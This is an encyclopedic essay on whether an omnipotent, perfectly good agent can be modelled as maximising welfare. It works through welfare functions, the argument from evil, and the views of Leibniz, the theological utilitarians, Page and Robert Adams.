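# Whether an omnipotent and perfectly good agent can be modelled as maximising welfare

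## What it would mean for a perfect agent to maximise welfare

A perfect agent is a being that is omnipotent, omniscient and perfectly good. Philosophers of religion call such a being God, though one can ask what it would choose without assuming that it exists. Many of them assume that it would bring about as much welfare as it could, where welfare means how well a life goes for the one who lives it. The argument from evil, the best-known argument against God's existence, often starts from this assumption and claims that a being with unlimited power and perfect goodness would have made a world with far less suffering than the actual one. Whether that argument works depends partly on whether "as much welfare as it could" picks out a definite choice, and on whether perfect goodness would require that choice.

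### The agent and its options

In this debate, perfect goodness is a quality of desire, character and action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfect Goodness* describes a perfectly good being as one whose agency nothing could morally surpass. It also takes this goodness to be of a familiar kind, so that, other things equal, a good being favours the well-being of humans and other sentient creatures and disfavours setbacks to it. John Stuart Mill gave the reason for insisting on this in 1865, when he objected that a divine goodness different in kind from human goodness might not be goodness at all.

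A world is a complete way things could be, including everyone who would ever exist. In *The Problem of No Best World*, Kraay (2010) describes the usual picture of creation, in which God surveys the worlds within his power and freely selects exactly one to make actual, on the basis of its value. A world without creatures is still a world, so creating nothing also counts as a selection, and the agent cannot abstain.

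To turn this picture into a model of maximisation one needs a welfare function, a rule that takes the welfare levels of everyone in a world and returns a single score. The usual notation is W(u₁, ..., uₙ), where u₁ is the first person's level, u₂ the second person's, and n the number of people. Let F be the set of worlds the agent could create, and let u(w) be the list of welfare levels in world w. The agent maximises welfare if it picks a world w* in F such that

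W(u(w*)) ≥ W(u(w)) for every w in F.

In words, it picks a world whose score no other available world exceeds. If two worlds share the highest score, either will do.

Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, use nearly the same formula for automated decisions such as mortgage lending. Their bank divides loans among applicants within a budget and gives nobody more than he asked for. The bank's decision affects only how a fixed set of applicants fare, whereas a creator also decides who exists, so n varies from world to world. No budget restricts the creator's F. In this model, omnipotence determines F, omniscience supplies the welfare levels, and goodness has to supply both W and the will to act on it.

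### Three worlds

Suppose F contains only three worlds. World A has two people at level 10 each, B has four people at level 6 each, and C has one person at level 21 and one at level 1.

| World | Welfare levels | Total | Average | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 24 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 21, 1 | 22 | 11 | 1 |

An agent that maximises total welfare creates B, one that maximises average welfare creates C, and one that maximises the welfare of the worst-off person (the "maximin" rule) creates A. All three maximise welfare, so the phrase "maximises welfare" is incomplete until someone specifies which function of welfare is maximised. A majority vote among the rules doesn't settle the matter, because A ranks above B on two of the three, B ranks above C on two, and C ranks above A on two.

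Each function implies a moral view. The web chapter *Population Ethics* defines total welfare as the number of people times their average level (N × Q). It gives the example of 100 people at level 10 and 200 people at level 5, which count as equally good because both total 1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* traces this to what Derek Parfit called the Impersonal Total Principle, on which enough additional lives can offset any loss in the quality of lives. Totalling therefore ranks 21 people at level 1 above the two people in A. Averaging avoids that result, but it ranks C first even though one of the two people there is at level 1. Maximin protects that person but gives no weight to differences in welfare above the lowest level.

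Functions also differ in whether each person's contribution is independent of everyone else's. Adding someone at level 6 raises the total by 6 in any world, but it lowers the average in A from 10 to about 8.7 and leaves the average in B unchanged. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, call functions with independent contributions additive. These include critical-level views, which subtract a fixed threshold from each person's level before adding. Small changes to the function can alter the choice. With a threshold of 2, A, B and C score 16, 16 and 18, so C replaces B at the top.

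An omniscient agent would know which of these functions is correct, if one of them is, but nobody else could use that function to predict what the agent would do until they had found it too. People are unlikely to find one that everybody can accept. *Population axiology* (Greaves 2017) reports proofs that, for certain lists of attractive requirements, no ranking of populations can meet every requirement on the list.

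The welfare-oriented goodness that the literature ascribes to God does not settle the choice either. If one person's level rises while everyone else's stays the same, none of the three scores falls, so all three functions are consistent with the idea that more welfare is better other things equal. But other things are not equal between A, B and C. If the same two people would live in A and C, C is better for one of them and much worse for the other, and B includes people who do not exist in A. An agent can therefore favour more welfare, other things equal, without maximising anything.

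### What the model takes for granted

Even with the function named, the model fits a perfect agent only if four conditions hold. One is that worlds can be ranked. W gives each world a single number, so using it assumes that any two worlds can be compared. Kraay notes that discussions of God's choice make this assumption. Koons (2006), in *What Does God Aim at Maximizing?*, rejects it. Following the theologian Austin Farrer, he denies that the world is a single thing with a value of its own, and he suggests that creating an earthworm and creating a human being may be incommensurable acts, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, observes that people may have to choose before they have finished judging their options. A perfect agent that cannot abstain would be in a similar position if some worlds could not be ranked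 against each other, but its difficulty would not come from ignorance, and more thought would not remove it.

The ranking must also have a highest-ranked world. Any list of three worlds has one on each function, but an omnipotent agent has more worlds to choose from. An agent that can create C can presumably create a world with two people at 21, which beats A, B and C on all three functions. It can presumably create one with two people at 22 as well, and if the series has no end, no world satisfies the rule.

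Even if there is a best world, the agent must also be bound to choose it, and this too is open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes ranking worlds by which would be morally preferable to have from ranking acts by how well the agent responded to the reasons she had. In a related discussion, the entry describes an executive who lays off a dozen workers, with an extensive severance package, because that is the best possible response to a crisis she did not cause. The layoffs are regrettable, but her conduct is faultless. The case shows that a bad feature of an outcome need not be a fault in the agent. It gives less support to the view that a perfect agent could pass over a better world, since the executive took the best option she had.

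Finally, the agent's ranking must be a ranking of welfare. *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* defines welfarism as the view that welfare is the only value that matters morally, and many philosophers of religion are not welfarists. Kraay, Chantler and Lougheed, in *God and Possible Worlds*, report that Bruce Reichenbach considers two accounts of value, one on which richness and variety make worlds better and another on which such things as pleasure and happiness do. They also report Lloyd Strickland's complaint that writers who count happy people attend to just one "worldly good" among several. Koons finds intrinsic value in a simple and regular order of nature. An uninhabited world has zero total welfare, and its average and worst-off levels are undefined, yet it might score well on an account that prizes variety or natural order. Sen also raises the possibility that a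 preference may depend on the process of choosing, including who chooses, in which case a list of welfare levels omits something that matters to the choice.

Widening what counts as value in this way makes the model easier to defend but less informative. If value can include anything the agent could care about, then "the agent maximises value" rules out very little.

### Aiming at a score and matching one

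To say that a perfect agent maximises welfare can mean that the agent *aims* at the highest score. Such an agent compares worlds by W and creates a world because no other scores higher. It can also mean only that the agent's choices *match* those of something with that aim, whatever the agent's own reasons. A function that fits an agent's choices in this second sense is a representation of them.

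An agent that creates A may want the worst-off person to do as well as possible. It may instead have promised two particular people a life at level 10, or it may dislike inequality and prefer a small group. The maximin function fits the choice in all three cases but describes the agent's aim only in the first. Other functions also fit, including an arbitrary one that scores A at 1 and everything else at 0. A single choice is therefore weak evidence of an agent's aim. A longer record of choices would rule out more functions, and choice theorists have studied which patterns of choice a function can represent.

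Objections to maximising often apply to only one of these claims. Koons, drawing on Bernard Williams, complains that an ethics of maximisation treats individual people as mere containers of pleasure and pain. This is an objection to the aim of maximising, so it wouldn't apply to someone who loved each person separately and whose choices happened to produce the highest total. To predict what the world would look like, we only need the agent's choices to match a function, but we have to specify which one. We can't infer anything about A, B and C from the fact that some function fits the agent's choices, but if the total fits, we can infer that the agent creates B.

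### The argument from evil

Van Inwagen (2005), in *The Problem of Evil*, uses the name "argument from evil" for reasoning that takes the fact that many bad things happen as grounds for the nonexistence of an omnipotent and morally perfect God. Koons gives a standard version in which the maximising assumption stands in the open:

1. If God existed, he would arrange the world in the best state he could.
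2. The best state he could arrange would contain little or no suffering.
3. The actual world contains a great deal of suffering.
4. Therefore God does not exist.

Premise 1 applies the choice rule to God. The argument requires only that God's choices match the rule, whatever the reasons for them. Premise 2 depends on both the function and the available options. If only A, B and C were available, an agent maximising the average would create a world where one person's life is barely above zero, so a best world can contain a life that goes poorly. Premise 2 is plausible because an omnipotent agent should be able to do better than such a compromise. Koons accepts the point for hedonistic utilitarianism, which counts only the surplus of pleasure over pain. If that theory were true, he writes, it would be hopeless to claim that an omnipotent being could not have arranged a better surplus than the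 actual one.

Koons says that most replies have challenged premise 2, as Alvin Plantinga's free will defence does by arguing that even an omnipotent being may be unable to have free creatures and also guarantee that they never do wrong. Koons instead challenges premise 1, and he thinks part of its appeal comes from an ambiguity. "God has a reason to minimise what is bad for creatures" may mean that he has a reason to reduce the sum of all such bads, or that, for each creature, he has a reason to reduce what is bad for that creature. Koons accepts the second reading and rejects the first. If the same two people would live in A and in C, concern for one of them favours C and concern for the other favours A, and on Koons's reading there need be no total that decides between them.

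The problem remains without premise 1, because another form of the argument does not use it. Maitzen's version concerns suffering that a perfect God "morally ought to have prevented and therefore would have prevented". This requires a standard that some worlds fail to meet, but no claim about which world is best. Kraay likewise reports that several philosophers have argued, without relying on a best world, that God ought to have made a better world than this one.

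Philosophers have taken four main positions on whether a perfect agent would maximise. Leibniz and others hold that it must choose the best world open to it. Some of their opponents hold that it may knowingly choose a lesser one. Tucker, in *Satisficing and Motivated Submaximization (in the Philosophy of Religion)*, finds that three prominent replies to arguments against God's existence assume that God can reject better worlds for one that is good enough. A third position is that the agent owes its goodness to individuals, not to a total. Marilyn McCord Adams (1987) raises a similar concern in *Duns Scotus on the Goodness of God*, where she contrasts God as a "producer of global goods" with God's goodness to individual suffering creatures and finds the latter more religiously relevant. The fourth position is that a perfect agent need not maximise anything. Koons holds this of God's aims for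 creation as a whole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mark Murphy argues that God needs no reason for not promoting creatures' well-being further than he does.

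## The view that a perfect agent must choose the best

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716), a German philosopher and mathematician, gave the best-known argument that a perfect agent must choose the best world open to it. Strickland (2006), in *Leibniz Reinterpreted*, finds a single argument behind Leibniz's view, in two parts: God exists, and God's nature ensures that he produces nothing but the best. The second part can stand without the first. Leibniz did not base his view on observing the world, and he often conceded that at a casual glance it seems open to improvement.

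### Leibniz's argument

In *The Best of All Possible Worlds*, a selection from his *Theodicy* (1710), Leibniz relies on two principles. One is the principle of sufficient reason, on which nothing happens without a reason why it is so and not otherwise. The other is that doing less good than one could shows a defect in the agent. Put together, the reasoning runs:

1. Every choice has a sufficient reason, and every will follows the option that seems best to it.
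2. A perfect agent is never wrong about which option is best, and it has the power to carry out its choice.
3. If it knowingly chose a lesser world, it would lack wisdom or goodness.
4. Therefore, if there is a best world, a perfect agent chooses it.
5. If there were no best world, the agent would have no sufficient reason to create any particular world, and it would create none.

Leibniz believed that God had created a world, so he concluded from step 5 that there is a best world and that we live in it.

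Step 1 covers bad choices as well as good ones. According to Strickland, Leibniz thought that people who do wrong also follow what looks best to them, but see it unclearly. A perfect agent would not make this mistake. Step 3 appears in a supplement to the *Theodicy*, *God, Evil and the Best of All Possible Worlds*, where Leibniz considers an objection whose first premise is that whoever does not choose the best lacks power, knowledge or goodness. He accepts this premise and denies only the next one, that God failed to choose the best. In the *Theodicy* itself, Leibniz counts even a good thing as a sort of evil when it prevents a better one.

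The principle of sufficient reason rules out a choice made for no reason, but an agent might have a reason to choose a lesser world. To exclude that, Leibniz needs the further claim that the strongest reason always favours the most valuable option. Robert Adams denies this claim because he thinks grace could lead a perfect agent to create less than the best. Step 3 is meant to exclude the choice of a lesser world by treating it as a fault, but anyone who thinks a perfect agent may make that choice will dispute that it is a fault.

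The principle of sufficient reason also requires that no two worlds tie for best. An ordinary maximiser can pick either of two worlds that share the highest score, but Leibniz's God cannot, because he would have no reason to prefer one to the other. Leibniz compares creation without a best world to a decree to make a sphere with no reason for any particular size, and a tie would raise the same difficulty. Senor, in *Defending Divine Freedom*, thinks a single best world very unlikely, because adding an elementary particle or a blade of grass to any candidate could produce a second world just as good. To resist this, Leibniz would have to hold that every difference between worlds affects their value, which is a much stronger claim than that God acts for reasons.

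The argument would be empty if whatever God chose counted as best because he chose it. Leibniz rejected that view, known as theological voluntarism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz on the Problem of Evil*, he thought God discovers what is good by consulting his own ideas, much as he discovers the geometrical properties of circles. Leibniz asked why anyone should praise God for what he has done if he would be "equally praiseworthy for doing the opposite". "God does the best" is therefore a substantial claim about the world, and its content depends on what makes one world better than another.

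### Leibniz's measure of the best

Leibniz, in his *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686), writes that God acts in the most perfect manner, both metaphysically and morally. Strickland distinguishes three kinds of perfection in Leibniz's writings. Physical perfection is pleasure or happiness, and moral perfection is virtue. Metaphysical perfection belongs to creatures of every kind, including those without intelligence, and is almost always what Leibniz means when he writes "perfection" without qualification.

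*The Ultimate Origin of Things*, Leibniz's 1697 essay, suggests how he would measure the goodness of a world. He says that the existing series of things is the one that brings the most essence, or possibility, into existence. He compares the creator to a builder with a fixed plot of land who puts up the most pleasing building he can, with as many elegant rooms as the site will take. The plot stands for the world's extent in time and space, into which God fits as great a variety of things as possible. This gives the creator something like a fixed limit to work within, which omnipotence alone would not, and makes it easier to see how there could be a maximum.

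Happiness is important in this scheme but does not override everything else. In the *Discourse*, Leibniz calls the happiness of minds God's principal aim, which God pursues as far as the general harmony of things permits. He states the limit more sharply in the *Theodicy*, in reply to the French philosopher Pierre Bayle, who had argued that a good God's gifts to creatures would serve only their happiness. Leibniz answers that the happiness of rational creatures is one of God's aims but "not his whole aim, nor even his final aim".

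Leibniz's example is God's gift of reason to people. He says that even if reason did them more harm than good, which he doesn't believe, giving it to them might suit the perfection of the universe, and that God would be blameworthy for withholding it. An agent concerned only with human welfare would withhold it in that case.

This shows that Leibniz's measure is not a welfare function. A welfare function must give two worlds the same score if each person's welfare is the same in both. Two such worlds could differ only in that one has a great variety of plants and minerals that make no difference to anyone's welfare. Total, average and lowest welfare would be the same in both, yet Leibniz would rank the more varied world higher. He remarks that Midas was less rich when he had only gold, and that nobody would call it reasonable to own a thousand well-bound copies of Virgil and no other book.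 In his view, a world containing only rational creatures, or only virtue, would likewise have less good in it.

The library example also shows that his measure is not additive, because the value of another copy depends on what is already on the shelves. Leibniz makes the same point about worlds, saying that a part of the best whole need not be the best that God could have made of that part. Rowe (2002), in *Can God be Free?*, gives the example of someone contemplating the torture of an innocent person. Feeling happy is good in itself and feeling unhappy is bad in itself, but the whole is much worse if the person feels happy at the thought than if they feel unhappy. A world could therefore improve when something bad replaces something good.

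Leibniz uses this structure against the argument from evil. He grants that God could have made a world without sin or unhappiness but denies that it would have been better. He infers this from the fact that God chose this world, since demonstrating it by comparing worlds would require him to know and present infinities. His reassurances about welfare rest on the same inference. Elsewhere in the *Theodicy*, he appeals to the City of God, the community of all rational beings, and says that an opponent cannot prove that evil exceeds good in it, given the inconceivable number of spirits it may include. This would be an adequate defence for someone who already accepts that God exists and chooses the best, but it gives nobody else a reason to think that the actual world is the best. A critic can also reverse the inference and argue that, because the world looks improvable, no perfect agent exists.

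### God as a utilitarian

Several eighteenth-century British writers, now known as theological utilitarians, treated happiness as more central to God's purposes than Leibniz had. They held that God wills the general happiness and that people ought to promote it because he wills it.

The Irish philosopher George Berkeley argued by elimination in *Passive Obedience* (1712) that God's end is the well-being of all people, in all nations and ages. God already has every perfection, so he cannot be seeking his own good and must be seeking the good of his creatures. Nor can he favour some people from the start. Only moral goodness could entitle one person to more of God's favour than another, but moral goodness consists in keeping God's laws, and those laws presuppose the end they serve.

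Berkeley thought that God's purpose is better served if people keep general rules without exception than if each person works out which act would produce the most happiness. He compared these rules to laws of nature, which hold even when they do harm. On this view, a God who aims at the greatest happiness may still allow particular harms, because stable rules do more good in the long run.

In *The Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy* (1785), the English clergyman William Paley argued from observation that God wishes his creatures to be happy. When God made the human species, Paley reasoned, he wished for its happiness, wished for its misery, or was indifferent to both. A God who wished for misery could have made every sensation painful, and if God were indifferent, it would be luck that our senses are so well supplied with pleasures. Paley also argued from how bodies work, noting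 that teeth are made for eating, though they sometimes ache. He concluded that we can find out what God wills by asking whether an act tends to increase or diminish the general happiness.

Paley's evidence suggests a maker who wants creatures to be happy, but not one who wants them to be as happy as possible. The usefulness of teeth suggests that their maker favours eating over toothache, but a maker who wanted the greatest possible happiness could have left out the toothache. Paley was clear, however, about what the greatest happiness would consist in. Writing about politics, he said that the quantity of happiness can grow only if there are more beings who feel or if they take more pleasure in what they feel. This is the total view, and an agent who applied it to worlds A, B and C would create B, which has four people at level 6.

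Joseph Butler, another English clergyman, had already questioned whether God is purely benevolent in *The Analogy of Religion* (1736). He suggested that divine goodness may be a disposition to make good, faithful and honest people happy, rather than "a bare single disposition to produce happiness". He added that an infinitely perfect mind might be pleased to see creatures behave in a way that suits their nature and their relations to each other.

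In World C, one person is at welfare level 21 and the other is at level 1. Suppose that the first is a cheat, the second is honest, and they swap levels. The total, the average and the lowest level all stay the same, so an agent that maximised any of them would have no reason to prefer either arrangement. Butler's God would prefer the one in which the honest person does well. A function that described this preference would have to depend on people's conduct as well as their welfare.

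A utilitarian can answer that a God who cared only about happiness would also reward honesty, because rewards encourage people to behave in ways that make others happy. Butler recognised this when he described pure benevolence as a disposition that would attend to how people behave only so far as this produced more happiness. The disagreement is about cases where rewards have no such effect, and it depends on whether a cheat's happiness is worth as much as an honest person's. Butler's "perhaps" limits his claim to the point that we cannot infer "God produces as much happiness as possible" directly from "God is good". He doesn't claim to know that God's goodness is sensitive to desert.

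### Modern versions

Richard Swinburne, a British philosopher of religion, defends a conditional form of Leibniz's claim in *The Existence of God* (second edition, 2004). He argues that a perfectly free agent has no irrational desires that could keep it from doing what it has most reason to do, and that an omniscient agent knows what that is. An agent with both properties therefore does the best action if there is one, or one of the best if several are tied. If every possible action has a better alternative, Swinburne expects only that the agent will do something good.

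Because of the condition, Swinburne does not have to prove that a best world exists, and ties cause him no trouble. But the first two cases still have an awkward consequence. Rowe, whom Senor quotes, objects that anyone who believes God created one of several equally good and unsurpassable worlds must defend the implausible claim that no world could be better than the actual one, with all its evil. Senor replies that even an omnipotent agent may be unable to bring about some of the best worlds, because they depend on what free creatures would choose. The believer then needs to claim only that the actual world is among the best that God could bring about.

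The philosopher Peter Forrest holds that God can choose the best without having moral virtue. In *Replying to the Anti-God Challenge* (2012), he responds to critics who claim that the case for an evil creator is about as strong as the case for a good one. Forrest's God has no moral character, good or evil, of the kind that people have. This God is good in the sense that it acts like a good consequentialist, who chooses acts for the value of their results. The proposal depends on the claim that an agent who sees what is valuable, and has no vices to interfere, will bring it about. Someone who thinks that an agent can recognise value and remain unmoved by it will want to know what moves a God without such a character.

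### Page's added term

Leibniz gave weight to order and variety in nature, and Paley to happiness. The physicist Don Page combines the two by treating the order of nature as a source of happiness for God. In *A Theological Argument for an Everett Multiverse*, Page (2012) begins with the hypothesis that the actual world is the best possible one, meaning that it contains the greatest possible surplus of pleasure over suffering, counting every conscious experience. For Page, paintings and the laws of physics have value only through the experiences they lead to.

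Page thinks that the universe on its own fails this test, because a universe without disasters, diseases and cruelty would have been happier, even if it needed less beautiful laws. Page (2014), in *Cosmological Ontology and Epistemology*, turns this into what he calls the Optimal Argument for the Existence of God:

1. The world is the best possible, in the sense that it maximises the pleasure within it.
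2. Most plausibly, the universe either exists in isolation or is the work of a God whose pleasure it affects.
3. The universe could have had more pleasure in it.
4. If God exists, the pleasure of God and creatures together may be at its maximum, given God's nature.
5. Therefore the universe probably does not exist in isolation, and God exists.

Page calls these assumptions highly speculative. They yield a definite model all the same. If g(w) is God's own enjoyment in world w, net of any grief he feels, Page's God maximises

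V(w) = u₁(w) + ... + uₙ(w) + g(w).

Two invented universes show what the added term does.

| Universe | Creatures' total | God's enjoyment | Overall total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elegant laws without exceptions | 24 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| Laws suspended to prevent suffering | 60 | 900 | 960 |

An agent that counted only creatures' welfare would create the second universe. Page's God creates the first, because if the laws were suspended, creatures would gain 36 units and God would lose 100. The best world then seems to be one whose laws have no exceptions, even though cancer and earthquakes follow from them. Page allows for a few exceptions, such as the Resurrection, but otherwise expects God to leave the laws alone, even letting every possible quantum outcome occur. The formula also sets no minimum for creatures' welfare. Their total in the first universe could fall to −39, and that universe would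 still rank higher than the second. Page believes there is much more happiness than that.

He anticipates the complaint that such a God is selfish. He answers that selfishness is wrong when someone protects a small benefit to himself and others lose more as a result, as when people in rich countries refuse to give away a tenth of their income although the poor would gain far more than the givers would lose. A God who kept a large benefit while others lost less would not be selfish in this sense. That answer will satisfy someone who already accepts the total view, but not anyone who objects to letting one being's large sum of welfare outweigh the suffering of many others.

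V is still a welfare function in form, because it adds up how well things go for everyone with experiences, including God. If two worlds have the same levels of welfare for creatures and for God, V gives them the same score, so it passes the test that Leibniz's measure fails. But V does not depend on creatures' welfare alone, and this matters for the argument from evil, which usually concerns the welfare of humans and animals.

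How much the model explains depends on what we can find out about g. Page reasons that God could have steered quantum events towards happier outcomes but apparently has not, which suggests to him that doing so would have reduced God's enjoyment. Here he infers God's enjoyment from God's choices. If we may always do that, some g will fit any choice, and "God maximises total pleasure" no longer predicts anything. Page partly avoids this problem by naming elegant laws as the source of the enjoyment, since physicists can look for such laws. But he lists as an open question why elegant laws should have value to God.

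The model also works only if God's enjoyment varies with what he creates. Berkeley assumed the opposite when he argued that a God who has every perfection cannot be seeking his own good. If God is perfectly happy whatever he does, g is the same in every world, and the comparison between worlds depends only on creatures' welfare. Senor argues similarly about value in general that, because every world God can create contains God, God's own goodness gives no reason to prefer one creation to another.

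Another difficulty is that when Page considers a universe without God, he allows any logically possible change of laws that would make it happier, but when he adds God, he maximises only within the limits of God's nature. A God who delighted just as much in a gentler universe would have allowed greater total happiness. Page can rule this out only if God could not have had different tastes, and he would need an independent reason to think so.

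### Freedom and gratitude

Rowe agrees with Leibniz that a perfect agent would create the best world if there is one, and he uses the point against traditional belief in God. Judaism, Christianity and Islam generally hold that God was free not to create at all and free to create a different world. But if God is necessarily omnipotent, omniscient and perfectly good, and one world is best, then he creates that world of necessity. He could neither have created another nor have refrained. Rowe concludes that we would have no basis for thanking or praising God for creating the world he did. Even if Adams is right that God has no duty to create the best, Rowe adds, a supremely perfect being would still do it, as an act beyond duty. (Rowe has a separate argument for the case where no world is best, in which he denies that a perfect agent could create anything.)

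Leibniz knew this objection from his own early work. In 1671 he wrote that God's perfection necessitates him to do the best. He later denounced that opinion, partly because a God who acted from necessity would not deserve praise. According to Strickland, his mature reply has two parts. God is under only a moral necessity, which makes it certain that a wise being will choose what is most fitting. And the worlds God passes over are still possible, because nothing in them is contradictory, so he had the power to create more than one world.

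The second part of this reply does not answer Rowe's point. Even if a lesser world contains no contradiction, the claim that a necessarily perfect being chooses such a world is contradictory if Leibniz is right that perfection requires choosing the best. O'Connor, in a review of Rowe's later book, also entitled *Can God Be Free?*, reports that Rowe and many other commentators think Leibniz failed to reconcile his principles with free choice. Samuel Clarke, an English philosopher who corresponded with Leibniz, held instead that nothing causes God's choice, not even God's belief about what is best, so the choice is certain but not physically necessary. Rowe answers that on Clarke's own account God could not have caused himself to choose otherwise, and that this alone means God is not free.

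The remaining part of Leibniz's position is compatibilist. A compatibilist holds that an agent can act freely even if something determines its actions, as long as that something comes from the agent. For Leibniz, an act is free when it comes from the agent's own nature without outside constraint. Nothing outside God constrains him, so on this view God is the freest agent.

Senor defends a version of this meant to appeal to people who are not compatibilists about human beings. He finds three kinds of case that motivate the idea that freedom requires the ability to refrain. Events before a person's birth may settle what she does, someone else may manipulate her, or an addiction or other compulsion may drive her. None of these applies to a perfect agent, because nothing came before it to fix its choices, nobody controls it, and it acts because it understands the reasons for and against. It lacks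 only the ability to act against what it sees to be clearly best, and Senor doubts that freedom requires the possibility of being irrational. O'Connor similarly argues that to choose freely is to be the ultimate origin of one's choice, which requires real alternatives for a created being but not for an uncaused one.

This is a good reply to the charge that a perfect agent resembles a puppet or an addict. It is less clear whether the reply shows that the agent deserves moral credit, partly because of an example Senor uses elsewhere in the paper. He imagines Adolf, whose murderous character is essential to him, and says that Adolf is not to blame for his murders, although his character prevents him from being good. By the same reasoning, an agent whose goodness is essential to it could be perfectly good without earning credit for what it does.

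Senor has a second defence that would survive this. Even if God earns no moral praise, people can praise him for what he is, as a loving and merciful source of everything else. Thanks, unlike this kind of praise, are for what someone has done. If a generous aunt's upbringing and religious convictions left her unable to resist sending you presents, you would still owe her thanks. Senor would say the same of an uncle who gives you something mainly to reduce his tax bill, as long as the uncle could see that the gift would benefit you.

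The uncle's case matters more for a maximiser than the aunt's, because she acts out of concern for the person who receives the present. Leibniz's God gives existence to the creatures "who are included in the best possible plan of the universe", so each of them exists because of its place in the plan. Creatures who fare well owe him thanks if it is enough that the giver foresaw the benefit. But if the giver must have acted for the recipient's own sake, they owe him thanks only if he had some concern for them beyond their contribution to the whole, whether or not he was free to choose otherwise.

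## The view that a perfect agent may choose less than the best

The best-known reply to Leibniz is *Must God Create the Best?* (1972), by the American philosopher Robert Adams. Adams rejects the claim that a perfectly good agent who created any world would have to create the best world it could. He doubts that there is a best world, but holds that even if there is one, God could create a lesser world and still be perfectly good.

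Adams argues only that people who hold the ethical views typical of Judaism and Christianity can consistently reject the claim. The claim is true on an act-utilitarian standard, which makes it a duty to bring about the best state of affairs one can, and Adams doesn't try to show that this standard is wrong.

Leaving utilitarianism aside, Adams sees two ways to defend the claim. The first is that an agent who knowingly created a lesser world would wrong someone, or would be less kind to someone than a perfectly good agent must be. The second is that the choice would show a defect of character even if it wronged nobody. Kraay (2021) notes in *Is motivated submaximization good enough for God?* that there may be other defences, so defeating these two would not refute the claim.

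### Who would have a complaint

Suppose that a perfect agent has only two worlds to choose from, D and E, and creates D. In D, Ann and Bob both live at welfare level 9. In E, two other people, Cath and Dev, both live at level 10. E has the higher total, average and lowest welfare, and nothing else about the two worlds affects their value.

If the agent has wronged anyone, it must be one of its creatures, since nobody else exists. Cath and Dev never exist, and Adams holds that only actual beings have rights, so nobody can wrong merely possible people like them or treat them unkindly. We talk of obligations to future generations, but he takes this to mean that if certain people are going to exist, we would wrong them by acting in certain ways. It doesn't follow that we owe it to them to bring them into existence.

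Ann and Bob do exist, but they would have gained nothing if the agent had created E, because they would not have been in it. Adams thinks God could plausibly create a world with three features:

1. None of its creatures would exist in the best possible world.
2. None of them has a life so miserable that it would have been better for that creature never to have existed.
3. None of them would have had a happier life overall in any other possible world.

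World D has all three. No creature in such a world would have been better off if its creator had made a different world, so Adams finds it obvious that the creator has not wronged or been unkind to anyone.

Adams expects most of the doubts to be about feature 3. Suppose the agent could also have created World F, with Ann at level 10 and Bob at level 7. Ann, living in D, might complain that God should have given her the better life. Adams would answer that she is asking for special treatment at someone else's expense. She might instead appeal to the principle that God should never create a world containing anyone who would have been happier in another. But only E of the three worlds satisfies that principle, since Ann would be happier in F than in D, and Bob would be happier in D than in F. If God had followed it, Ann would never have lived, so she can't say that she lost anything because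 God ignored it.

Adams finds the question of kindness harder. If being kind to people means promoting their happiness, God has been less than perfectly kind to Ann. Adams replies that God may still have been very kind to her, and that a perfectly good agent may limit its kindness to one person for a weighty enough reason. Believers in a best world often accept such limits too, because some creatures in that world might have been happier in another. Adams counts the desire to create and love all of a certain group of creatures as one such reason.

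Kraay reports two objections to this part of the argument. Michael Levine objects that its account of personal identity is stipulative and counterintuitive. Adams can answer that he only needs God to be able to create some world whose creatures could not have existed in the best one, which doesn't require that every change in circumstances produces different people. David Basinger accepts the account of identity but insists that God may still wrong individuals in a world with all three features. Adams's best answer is in a footnote, where he allows that people can have a right to something that would not benefit them, for instance because somebody promised it, but sees no plausible reason to think that they have a right not to be created. Anyone who thinks that God has wronged Ann must therefore name the right that God violated.

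Grover (2003), in *This world, ‘Adams worlds’, and the best of all possible worlds*, accepts that the creator of a world that meets Adams's conditions wrongs nobody. He observes that every lifeless world meets these conditions, since it contains no creature that could fail them. Perfect goodness must therefore require more than wronging nobody, and Adams's case depends heavily on what he says about character.

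### Choosing what to bring into existence

Critics often put a different case to Adams. A couple want a child with a severe intellectual disability, so that they can love it and help it develop as far as it can. They take a drug that damages their reproductive cells and conceive such a child. They care for it devotedly, and it is happy on the whole. Adams agrees that the couple have done something wrong, but he denies that they have wronged the child, because any child they conceived without the drug would have had a different genetic constitution and so would have been someone else.

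If the couple did not wrong the child, their critics need another account of what they did wrong. One proposal is that it is wrong to knowingly create a being less excellent than one could have created. A perfect agent that followed this principle would have to create the best.

Adams gives two counterexamples to the principle. Nobody blames a man for breeding goldfish when he could have bred dogs or pigs, which are more intelligent and capable of higher satisfactions. And if a drug would give a couple's child superhuman intelligence and better prospects of happiness, Adams thinks the couple could refuse it without doing wrong or showing a defect of character, though he expects some disagreement. He replaces the principle with a narrower one: it is wrong for human beings to knowingly have offspring who are notably deficient compared with normal human beings. He bases this on people's duty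 to respect God's purposes for human life. Because the duty concerns human procreation, it does not prevent God from creating lesser beings.

The goldfish case is a weaker defence of a creator than it seems. A breeder has limited space and money, and he may simply like fish. If the principle applied only to agents who give up nothing by choosing the better option, the goldfish case would not be a counterexample, and the principle would still apply to a perfect agent. Adams himself remarks that an "other things being equal" clause would presumably not excuse an agent choosing a world. The remaining case is the couple who refuse the drug, and readers who think they should take it will not find Adams's reply convincing. His explanation of the narrower principle also depends on theology, so anyone who doesn't share it will need another account of what the first couple did wrong.

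### Grace

Plato thought that only a defect such as envy could lead a creator to make less than the best. Adams answers that a virtue, grace, could also lead to this choice. He defines grace as a disposition to love others whether or not they deserve it. Gracious people see what is valuable in those they love and don't worry whether they could have found more of it in someone else. A gracious God could therefore create and love creatures less excellent than others he might have made.

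Adams cites the way believers pray as evidence that this ideal belongs to Judaism and Christianity. Believers thank God for their existence as an undeserved favour and do not usually praise his good judgement in creating them. In the eighth Psalm, the psalmist is surprised that God cares about human beings at all. Adams thinks this fits badly with the idea that God made us because he would otherwise have failed to bring about the best.

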